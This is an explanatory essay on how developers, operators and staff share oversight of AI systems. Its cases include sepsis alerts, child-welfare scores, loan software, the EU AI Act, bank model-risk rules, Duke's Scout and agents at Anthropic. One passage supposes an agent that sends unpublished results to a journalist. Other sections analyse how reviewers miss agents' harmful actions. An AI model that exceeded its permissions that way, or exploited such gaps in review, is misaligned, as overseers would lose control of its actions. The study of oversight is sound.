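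A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes can also flag the same patient repeatedly. Counting each score separately, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. They recommend silencing repeat alerts, and simulated doing so for eight hours after the first. Silencing saves a lot of work, but a nurse who dismisses the first alert may get no prompt if the patient deteriorates three hours later. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

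Some hospitals deal with low precision by having nurses screen the alerts, as Duke did. AHRQ, a US government health agency, describes a 24-hour team at the WellSpan health system that checks sepsis alerts remotely before contacting a patient's doctor or nurse. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received alerts from a different model and passed on about 55% of them. Patients whose alerts reached a doctor were more likely to get antibiotics in time. Notifying the doctor may have caused this, but nurses presumably passed on the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated faster anyway.

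### When staff override a wrong score

The nurses at Duke could add what they found in the record, but they deferred to the doctor. Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a more direct role in decisions. In 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect, to help them decide which to investigate. Reports with the highest scores are investigated unless a supervisor agrees otherwise.

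After a software fault miscalculated some of a model's scores, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), examined whether staff could tell when the model was wrong. They compared the scores staff had seen with those the model should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

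Nobody had told the staff which scores were wrong, so they must have relied on other information, such as the allegation they had heard and the family's records, which they could look up. The result is good evidence that people with their own information can catch some errors. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer who sees only the score would catch them, or that staff would notice a fault that corrupts both the records and the score. It also shows only that staff departed from miscalculated scores, not that they made the right decision for the child.

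Kawakami and colleagues later watched and interviewed the county's staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They concluded that staff drew on details of the case that the model did not capture, and on their own beliefs about what the tool could and couldn't do. Staff also saw a mismatch between the prediction and their job. The model estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years, while hotline staff need to judge whether the child is safe now. An accurate prediction of removal can still be a poor guide to the child's immediate safety. Pressure from the organisation also affected how closely staff followed the score, so their decisions to override it depended on more than their knowledge.

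### Telling the person affected

Bank staff may have to deliver a decision they did not make and cannot change. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers about the AI systems they used: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work was scheduled or guided by software. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. All five bank employees used automated underwriting, in which software approves or refuses a loan.

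Lee and colleagues call these employees *explainers-of-record*, because customers met them in person and expected them to explain the software's decisions. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Sometimes the software returned little more than "no" or "refer with caution". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and said he could only offer them an apology.

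The employees wanted reasons they could pass on to customers, especially what a customer could change to get a different result. Two branch managers also wanted to register exceptions, such as bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. In their experience, these bankruptcies were a poor guide to how someone would handle a new loan. The software gave the managers few ways to add that context, so they could do almost nothing about outcomes they had to defend.

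Five employees are enough to show that the position exists, but not how common it is. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers for this study or check the refusals against later repayment, so the branch managers may have been wrong about some of their exceptions. Even if every refusal was sound, a customer who hears only "no" can't correct a mistake or plan what to do next.

Better reasons from the software would help less when the data are wrong. After the payroll fault, telling the wrongly refused applicant to earn more would have been useless, because the applicant already had the higher income. If an employee had read out the monthly figure the model used and asked whether it was correct, the applicant could easily have exposed the fault. People affected by a decision often know things about the data that nobody at the lender knows, but they need to be told what data the model used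 and whom to contact if they disagree.

Clinicians at Duke rarely had to work out how to explain a score to a patient, since the doctor made the diagnosis and could give medical reasons for it. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed only clinicians, so their study leaves open whether patients would have wanted to know that a model had prompted the phone call.

### Writing down the reason

The breast screening programme that Procter and colleagues studied has a simple way of recording reasons. The radiographer who takes the images notes on a paper form what the films can't show, such as a mole or pain the woman has mentioned. The first radiologist marks whether to recall her for more tests and adds a few words, in one case only "new". The second radiologist can read that comment before adding another. The notes sit beside a sketch of the breast, so readers can tell which feature each one refers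 to.

A short note explaining why someone overrode a score helps the next person pick up the case and lets an outsider reconstruct the decision later. These notes also help with monitoring, since several in one morning about the same mismatch would give the operations team something to investigate before any alert fired.

At the lender, about 400 of 2,000 weekly applications go to loan officers. Writing a one-minute note on each would take nearly seven hours a week. Requiring notes only on overrides would take less time but would not record why officers agreed with the other scores. Shared notes can also make a second opinion less independent, since the first reader's note may sway the second reader.

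### What good interpretation depends on

Staff need time to interpret model outputs, and those with the most authority are often the busiest. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Duke therefore had nurses read the tool's output. Nurses traditionally assess patients in person, but these nurses saw enough flagged patients to become skilled at assessing sepsis from records alone. The hospital also created a full-time post to work with the staff who used the tool or were affected by it.

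Knowledge of the case can come from a record, a conversation or an examination, and it is most useful when it wasn't in the model's input. A nurse who only rereads the test results the model has processed may catch a typing error, but she adds less than a doctor who has just seen the patient sit up and eat lunch.

Knowledge of the model's limits is harder to get. One radiologist told Lee and colleagues that he wanted a tool for detecting bleeds to warn him when a scan's slice thickness or angle might make it less reliable. He also said that the tools showed everyone the same information, whatever their experience. Expert users wanted a brief signal to check against their own view, while trainees needed a fuller account to learn from. Staff can learn how a model behaves by using it, and at Duke they seem to have overestimated it at first and adjusted later. But they can learn only from the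 results they hear about. Several Duke doctors asked for feedback on patients they had missed and the model had caught. Without it, a doctor would remember the false alarms that had interrupted her but might never hear about the patients she had sent home too soon.

An override button alone does not make people free to disagree with a model. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team usually followed the software's recommendation, and that anyone who chose differently had to justify it to the others, while those who agreed did not. Such a rule gives a busy person with doubts a good reason to keep quiet. An organisation could make the burden more equal by asking for a short reason in a random sample of decisions, whether or not the person followed the model.

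## How oversight is divided among developers, operators and decision-makers

*Human oversight* is the deliberate work of people who can notice, question, correct or stop what an AI system does. Developers, operators and decision-makers normally each do part of it. A nurse or loan officer who distrusts a model's output can often refuse to follow it but can rarely get the model changed. Changing it requires someone at the operator to take the report seriously and, usually, someone at the developer to act on it.

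| Role | What it can see | What it can change | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The code, training data and test results, plus any live data that operators share | The model, the inputs it uses and the instructions for running it | Whether the system works as described for its stated purpose |
| Operator | The inputs, outputs, alerts and logs for every case it handles, and any outcomes it records | Data feeds, thresholds, staffing, permitted uses, and whether the system runs at all | Whether the system suits its setting and whether anyone is watching it |
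| Decision-maker | The person or file at hand, the output and sometimes the reasons for it | One decision at a time | That decision, as far as he or she was free to make it differently |

The people who understand a case can't change the model. Developers can, but they don't see the case. They know how the model treats a missing blood test, but not why a particular patient missed hers. The operator is between the two groups and holds the logs, but needs someone who can interpret them. A clinic's only IT technician can confirm that the software is running, but may not know how to calculate what share of its warnings were correct. A large hospital can hire an analyst to do that, but the analyst won't know the patients either.

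The gap between two roles is narrower when one organisation fills both, but it remains. A bank's model builders and branch staff, for example, may work in different cities and never speak.

### One fault, three roles

Suppose a hospital buys a model that warns nurses when a patient may be deteriorating. The model uses the latest pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate from the health record, and about one in five of its warnings is right. One ward then gets handheld monitors that store their readings and upload them every four hours. The record stamps each reading with its upload time, which the model treats as the time of measurement.

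At 2 p.m. a nurse finds that a patient's blood pressure is low and calls a doctor, who treats him. By 6 p.m. he is better, but the monitor then uploads the 2 p.m. reading and the model flags him as deteriorating. The nurse can see that he isn't, and tells a colleague that the warnings are always late. She dismisses this one by choosing "patient stable" from a short menu that has no option for "late".

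The hospital's analyst has a log of every warning. Her monthly report shows that the share of correct warnings on that ward has fallen from 20% to 12%. The log records only when each reading was uploaded, so she can't tell from it whether any were late. She assumes that the ward is admitting healthier patients and raises the ward's warning threshold to spare the nurses false alarms. The nurses now get fewer warnings, including fewer that would have come in time.

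Each hospital sends the vendor one figure per quarter. If this hospital has 20 wards that produce equal numbers of warnings, its figure falls from 20% to 19.6%. The engineer who reads the figure knows that the model is meant to receive the time of measurement. She would have recognised the fault from a single patient record showing both times, but nobody sends her such a record.

All three people acted reasonably on what they could see. The nurse's remark contained most of the diagnosis, but it was reduced to a menu choice, then a percentage, then a small part of an average. Written reports can lose their detail in the same way. If a report goes through a ward manager, a help desk, an analyst and the vendor's support staff, and each passes on the important detail 70% of the time, that detail reaches an engineer only 24% of the time. The vendor also needs to pass information back, for example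 by telling this hospital if another one reported the same fault last spring.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between the developer and the operator. Like the documentation duties, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The developer builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the operator to put in place.

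Article 26 requires the operator to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator must also monitor the system according to those instructions and, where it controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. The Article places no separate duties on the employee who oversees the system.

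Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including data that operators supply. Under Article 73, the developer must also report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For AI that is itself a medical device, reports of harm to patients are made mainly under medical device law instead.

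On paper this is a complete route from the ward to the regulator, but the late warnings could still go unreported. The hospital has to follow the vendor's instructions when monitoring the system, and if those don't mention timestamps, it could comply and still miss the fault. The rule on input data is more promising, since the hospital chose the new monitors and arguably had to check that their readings still suited the model. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect performance data but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. The deadlines in Article 73 start only once somebody knows that a serious incident has happened, and here nobody has linked any patient's harm to the system.

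It may also be hard to tell whether an organisation has complied. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that it is difficult to turn legal requirements for oversight into testable criteria. An inspector can check that a hospital has named and trained an overseer, but it is much harder to check whether she would notice a late warning.

### Builders, validators and auditors in banks

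Banks have a longer tradition of dividing this work. In the United States, the standard reference from 2011 was a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The new guidance still describes separate jobs. Developers build and test a model, with advice from the business staff who will use it. Validators then judge whether it performs as expected, usually before its first use. They examine the design and the choice of data, compare outputs with real outcomes and decide whether the model needs correcting. Internal auditors check whether the bank manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the validators' analysis.

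The central idea is *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to judge it objectively, and enough standing in the organisation to get it fixed. The analyst in the hospital example had some of the expertise, but nobody had given her the job of questioning the vendor's assumptions, and she may not have had the standing to make the vendor answer. When the new monitors arrived, a validator might have asked what each input's timestamp meant. The guidance also recommends looking at risk across models that share data, which would help when one changed feed affects several models.

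Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model should learn how it works, have someone validate it and compare its outputs with outcomes, even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods as proprietary. A bank can do much of this without the code. For example, if it records which borrowers defaulted, it can test a vendor's credit model against those records as well as it can test a model it built itself.

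Much of this arrangement is optional, however. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, describes the new approach as more explicitly risk-based and non-prescriptive, while keeping the core of the 2011 framework.

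The guidance also places modest weight on independent structure, stating that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That is sensible for a small team that can't afford a separate department. But a reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch has a reason to be less thorough, and the guidance itself mentions conflicting incentives between developers and validators. Neither the old arrangement nor the new one comes with published figures on how many faults validators catch, so the case for separating validation from development rests mostly on supervisors' experience.

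The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so each bank decides what controls these systems need. A US bank therefore has detailed advice on who should check a model that scores loan applications, but very little on who should check an agent that corresponds with the applicants. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced that the three agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including agents.

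### Clinical ownership and central stewardship at Duke

Duke's hospitals provide a recent example of how oversight of a language model can be divided. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a platform that searches one patient's record and answers a clinician's question with a citation for every claim. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built and runs Scout, so it is both developer and operator, although it rents the underlying language models. Over 11 months, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks.

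Yeh and colleagues describe a division between *clinical ownership* and *central stewardship*. Frontline clinicians write the instructions for a task, such as summarising an admission, and judge whether the results are good enough. The institute manages security, computing capacity, costs, training and support. Clinicians can save an instruction for reuse, and they need more evidence when more people will rely on it.

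| Who will use the saved task | Evidence needed | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | None beyond the approval of Scout itself, but the user checks every output | The user |
| About 1–5 people | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least five patients | The local team |
| About 6–20 people | At least 30 runs evaluated, for safety as well, and teaching material | The local team, with central review |
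| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated fact-checks and audits, with major findings reported | The health system's governance body |

A task tested on five patients has to get all five right to exceed 85% accuracy. A task that is accurate for only 80% of patients will do that about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026, two of the 752 saved tasks had completed approval for the whole health system, so individual users and small groups were still doing nearly all of the checking.

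Two faults show why Duke needs both kinds of oversight. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a task that drafts discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only someone who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The team changed the task so that it copied medication details word for word and did no arithmetic. It then added the same rule to the instructions that govern every Scout answer, which protected people who had never used the discharge task. The correction took until June, but no faulty summary had reached a patient's chart.

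The institute found the other fault in its own tests in May. The part of Scout that gathers evidence could fail after it had begun to return results. The software checked for evidence only once, at the end of that part's turn rather than just before Scout wrote its answer, so in principle Scout could have answered without any supporting evidence. Engineers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release. A clinician might have noticed a strange answer but could hardly have traced it to the timing of the check.

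Both reports reached someone who could act on them, because the clinicians were evaluating the tool in a formal process and the engineers worked for the same organisation. But informal reporting became too slow as use grew, so the institute replaced it with an error form inside Scout. Each use of a saved task also leaves a record of the response and its citations, so staff can find the users a fault may have affected.

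Clinical and central responsibilities sometimes overlap. The central team removed a shortcut for searching a patient's whole history because such a search typically cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Clinicians can still enter the dates by hand. But how far back to look is partly a medical question, and a busy doctor may accept the shorter period without thinking about it.

Yeh and colleagues work at the institute that built Scout. They report that they could not compile a complete series of incidents, and they did not establish any effect on patient safety. The two faults show that the arrangement can work well, but not how often it fails to catch a fault.

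A hospital that buys from a vendor has a harder task. Its clinicians could still have caught the dose error, and its staff could have changed the discharge task if the product allowed it. But only the vendor could have changed the instructions behind every answer, and it would have done so on its own schedule, after weighing other customers' requests. Similarly, hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model could choose the score that triggered a warning, but Epic decided whether the model kept using antibiotic orders as an input.

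A contract can narrow the gap if the hospital negotiates it before depending on the product. The hospital needs access to the inputs behind each output, notice of changes, a named engineer who receives fault reports, and a deadline for replies. It also needs someone on staff who can tell a fault in the product from a fault in the hospital's own data, because a vendor with many complaints will reasonably deal first with those that include an example.

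### Three accounts of good oversight

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a week-long seminar in 2025 for researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They treat oversight as a job separate from the task it protects, and divide it into three layers. *Real-time oversight* corrects individual outputs. *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many cases and changes the model, the task or the organisation. *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. People can work in more than one layer, and part of their job is to alert another layer to problems they can't fix themselves.

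The main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient and reports it. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of errors, a committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and informs the vendor.

Oversight works only if the overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and are able to act, and if a workable remedy exists. On the ward with the late warnings, the analyst lacked the right information because her log didn't include the time of measurement.

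Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is the right aim, but it is hard to measure on one ward, where serious harm is rare and many other things affect it. They also offer a template for recording who oversees what, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring exercise, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Such a practical finding is encouraging, but the researchers applied the template themselves and did not test whether organisations that use it have fewer failures.

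In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) approach oversight from the perspective of the person doing it. They gave 12 psychologists and computer scientists, in groups of three, 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading everything because grading was the job they knew, but they found this inefficient and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of what an overseer is supposed to do. When they designed their own screens, two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that users would not feel obliged to judge every one.

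Motivation also affected which errors people looked for. One participant searched for students whom the model had marked too harshly, and found this satisfying. Another focused on answers with full marks, and felt bad about lowering the scores. If overseers come to favour the more pleasant search, generous mistakes will go uncorrected. The same could happen with loan officers, who may prefer overturning a refusal to questioning an approval.

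Faas and colleagues connect their findings to four conditions that Sterz and others have set for an effective overseer. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct (she isn't exhausted, for instance) and the intention to do the job properly. The evidence for Faas and colleagues' design advice is thin, because the participants were students and young researchers doing an exercise and the study did not measure whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors.

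AI agents pose a different problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well write the replies herself, but if she only reads a monthly summary, she learns too late that the agent sent unpublished results to a journalist. Baum and colleagues therefore want much of the oversight to happen before the agent acts.

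In Baum and colleagues' scheme, a human supervisor writes a *normative agenda* for an AI agent: rules, limits, values, and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's stated reasons, and revises the agenda. The scheme draws partly on Thomas Sheridan's work on automated machinery, which divides a supervisor's job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. As a process becomes more automatic, monitoring each step becomes less practical, and more of the supervisor's influence comes from planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

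Baum and colleagues also distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from more distant ones. An agent can respond perfectly to an immediate reason, such as a free hour in the calendar, and still ignore a distant one, such as the group's commitment to keep results confidential. A human assistant picks up such commitments by working with colleagues. They argue that an agent can't be relied on to do so, so somebody has to write the commitments down.

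Each of the three accounts implies a different failure on the ward with the late warnings. For Gaube and colleagues, the nurse had no way to pass her observation to the people who could use it. Faas and colleagues would be more likely to ask whether anyone had told the nurse that reporting odd warnings was part of her job, and whether she ever heard what came of it. On Baum and colleagues' account, someone should have decided in advance that the system must not issue a warning from a reading more than, say, an hour old. Applying that rule would also have required the measurement time, so writing it might have exposed the fault before the monitors went into use.

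The sharpest disagreement is about checking a system while it runs. Gaube and colleagues make this one of their three layers, but concede that it may be infeasible for systems in which many agents interact. Baum and colleagues think that, for agents, it has limits that better staffing can't remove, and they reserve it for situations in which the agenda calls for a person. Their approach requires a lot of foresight, however, because people can write rules only for problems they have imagined. Other problems have to be found by inspecting the logs afterwards, which didn't help the hospital's analyst. Baum and colleagues do expect failures in writing the agenda, in translating it into the system, in the agent's compliance and in the later inspection, and they would place responsibility differently in each case.

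The psychologist Markus Langer is an author of all three papers, and several of his co-authors worked on two, so the papers' similar conclusions are not independent. Their shared view is that oversight has to be somebody's deliberate and properly equipped job. This view is persuasive mainly because of the arguments for it. None of the papers shows that an organisation that adopted its advice had fewer accidents.

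### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the Duke nurses, argued in a 2019 paper that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. She called this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb force that would otherwise reach the driver.

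One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light in the control room had gone out, and the operators thought this meant the valve was shut. It meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Accounts of the accident emphasized the operators' mistakes, although the design of the control room had made those mistakes likely.

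The same thing could happen on the ward. Suppose a patient dies after a nurse dismisses a warning. The log includes her name, the time and the words "patient stable", but not the upload delay or the vendor's assumption about timestamps. The analyst's change of threshold is in another file. An investigator who starts with the log will find the nurse first and may not look much further. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that overseers can become scapegoats when an organisation gives them responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

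Elish bases her argument on a few well-known accidents, which illustrate a pattern but don't show how common it is. Organisations also receive some of the blame, and sometimes most of it, when an inquiry is thorough. Her point matters most for small failures that never get an inquiry, where a manager reads one record and speaks to one employee.

When the whole organisation is held responsible for a fault, rather than named individuals, people tend to leave it for someone else to deal with, as the hiring exercise suggested. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, a trade article, quotes several executives who favour a named owner for each important use of an AI agent. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," says one. Another says accountability lies with whoever owns the process, not whoever was closest to the mistake. ITPro adds that the owner must have the authority to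 change the process or suspend it.

These are opinions from people whose companies mostly sell software or services to businesses. One executive quoted by ITPro accepts that a vendor may share responsibility for a defect, but argues that a customer who connects an agent to its own systems can't simply blame the vendor for the results. This argument has considerable merit, since the customer chose what the agent may do, but it is also convenient for the vendor, which chose what to tell the customer about how the agent behaves.

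Baum and colleagues defend named responsibility more carefully. They hold that the person who sets an agent's rules is answerable for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. Being answerable, for them, means owing the people affected an account of one's reasons, which is less than deserving punishment. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that if two people write equally careful rules, the one whose agent happens to cause harm will have far more to answer for.

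A hospital that put a nurse's name on rules the vendor wrote would be making her a crumple zone. It is fair to hold a named person responsible if she could have learned of the problem beforehand, had the power and time to do something about it, and could object without being punished. It also has to be clear in advance what she is responsible for. If her employer withheld any of these conditions, the responsibility moves to whoever did so.

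By that standard, it is fair to ask the nurse on the ward why she chose "patient stable", but she could not have known about the timestamps. The analyst could have telephoned the ward before she raised the threshold. That is a fair expectation only if her workload allowed it, and if she looks after sixty models on one day a month, her manager is responsible. The vendor knew that the model needed the time of measurement and should have said so in the instructions. The person at the hospital who approved the new monitors had the authority to delay them and plenty of time to ask which systems used their readings, and would have been a far better named owner than anyone on the ward.

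## What human reviewers catch, and how AI agents change their load

Operators often have a person approve an output before it takes effect, in case it is wrong. For example, a loan officer confirms a score, or an engineer accepts an AI agent's change to a program. This protects people only to the extent that the reviewer notices the errors.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail, which tends to be when the plant is already running abnormally. Taking over requires skill, but the operator gets little practice because the controls usually do the work. Bainbridge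 added that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) found that experience reduced radiologists' automation bias but did not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, showing them a suggested grade for each image that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

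The system in this experiment was wrong 30% of the time, and a hospital would not buy a system with that error rate. Seeing so many mistakes also gave the radiologists reason to become suspicious. A more accurate system might therefore produce stronger automation bias per mistake, but the experiment didn't test that.

Rare errors are also harder to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, partly because they gave up sooner when tools were rare. These were simple laboratory pictures, and missing a tool harmed nobody, but an operator should still be wary of testing reviewers on a set in which half the cases are bad. If the same pattern held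 for AI outputs, a reviewer who caught 93% of the bad cases in that test might catch only 70% at work if one case in a hundred there was bad.

The best recent evidence on the effects of lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced a tool for spotting adenomas. The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop that appeared within months. Doctors were not assigned at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The result is a serious warning but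 not proof that using the tool weakened doctors' skills.

### Fifty harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, such as sending an email or changing a customer's record, and 50 of them would cause harm. A reviewer checks every action, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. She catches 40 harmful actions and misses ten. She also stops about 498 harmless actions, so only about one in 13 of her stops is justified.

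Colleagues will complain about the emails she holds up, and she may respond by stopping an action only when she is fairly sure it is harmful. She might then halt 1% of the harmless actions, or about 100, but catch only 60% of the harmful ones, or 30. She has raised her threshold for objecting, but she may be just as able to tell good actions from bad. The operator has to decide whether 398 fewer interruptions justify letting through ten more harmful actions.

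If a second reviewer is equally good, judges independently and can also stop an action, the pair will catch 48 of the 50 and halt about 970 harmless ones. But two people who read the same summary on the same screen are unlikely to be independent, and the ten actions that the first reviewer missed are probably harder to recognise than the 40 she caught. The second reviewer will therefore add fewer than eight catches, while taking just as long to read everything.

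### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green used this sort of evidence to argue, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that government policies ask for. He examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions or require a person to have discretion or meaningful input, and argued that such policies also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm, point to the official who reviews its outputs and avoid the question of whether to use the algorithm at all. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

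Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. He called this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

The main factual objection to Green's argument is that reviewers sometimes do better than it suggests. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, for example, were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, but they had their own information about each family, which many reviewers lack. Gaube and colleagues offer a more constructive framework, which treats oversight as a job that organisations can equip people to do. They see poor results from badly supported reviewers as a reason to give them better information and real authority, not as proof that review can't work.

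These positions are closer than they look, since Green would accept human oversight that an agency had shown to be effective. They differ over what to do when that evidence is missing. If the agency would run the system anyway, a reviewer who catches a few errors is better than none. But if regulators allow the system only because a person reviews its outputs, a weak review can do more harm than good, since without it the system might never have gone into use. Green's argument is strongest in this second case and applies less to a company that voluntarily adds a reviewer to a system it already runs.

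### How many reviewers a stream of actions needs

A model that scores loan applications creates at most one decision per application. An AI agent can take dozens of actions on a single task, and one employee can run several agents at once. Most operators therefore can't have people check everything. They let the agent act alone in routine cases and *escalate* the rest, meaning that the agent has to stop and ask. The staffing this requires follows from a short formula:

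reviewers needed = actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ 60

If agents take 600 actions an hour and escalate 5% of them, human reviewers receive 30 cases an hour. At four minutes per review, those cases take two hours of work, so the operator needs two reviewers working continuously. If the agents become twice as fast and nothing else changes, the operator needs four.

Two reviewers is also the bare minimum. Requests arrive in clusters, and reviewers who are busy every minute can't catch up after a cluster, so the queue tends to keep growing. With a third reviewer, the average wait would be a little under two minutes, under the standard queueing assumptions that requests arrive at random and review times vary widely. An operator that budgets for exactly two people will probably end up with either a backlog or reviewers who spend two minutes on decisions that need four.

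Review times also depend on how much the agent has done since a person last looked. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work is about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Anthropic reports that the threshold for the longest 0.1% of stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A person who returns after 45 minutes may have a long series of connected steps to check, and a mistake in an early one may affect all the others. Even if reviews average four minutes, a few may need an hour to be done properly.

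### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic's employees use its Claude models for much of their work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that people worked. They conclude that human attention has become the main limit on what the agents can produce.

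Employees increasingly use Claude to manage other work by Claude. Setting up, directing and supervising agents accounted for 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The study's term for this is "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what agents are doing. The 22% is a share of sessions with Claude, though some coverage reports it as a share of employees' working time, which would be a much stronger claim.

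Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. In a one-hour session, that means 12 minutes of work and 48 of waiting. Making the agent twice as fast would save only six minutes, while halving the wait would save 24. The figure doesn't show what people were doing while the agents waited. They might have been answering another agent, in a meeting or at lunch. The software engineer Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle surgeon, so an operator may be right to let it wait.

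Many employees could not read everything the agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week for it. Different numbers have appeared elsewhere, probably because the study also breaks the estimate down by department. Hochstein reads that chart as 12 hours a week in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, where the total exceeds the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. Presumably much of this is intermediate material that nobody needs to read, but someone has to decide which parts those are.

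The agents also send people requests without indicating which are urgent. Fortune quoted one employee who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An engineer compared the agents to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened and sounds as worried as another who has cut a finger. Some staff have built an agent to sort other agents' requests. This may save time, but if the sorting agent ranks a serious request too low, a person might see it late or never.

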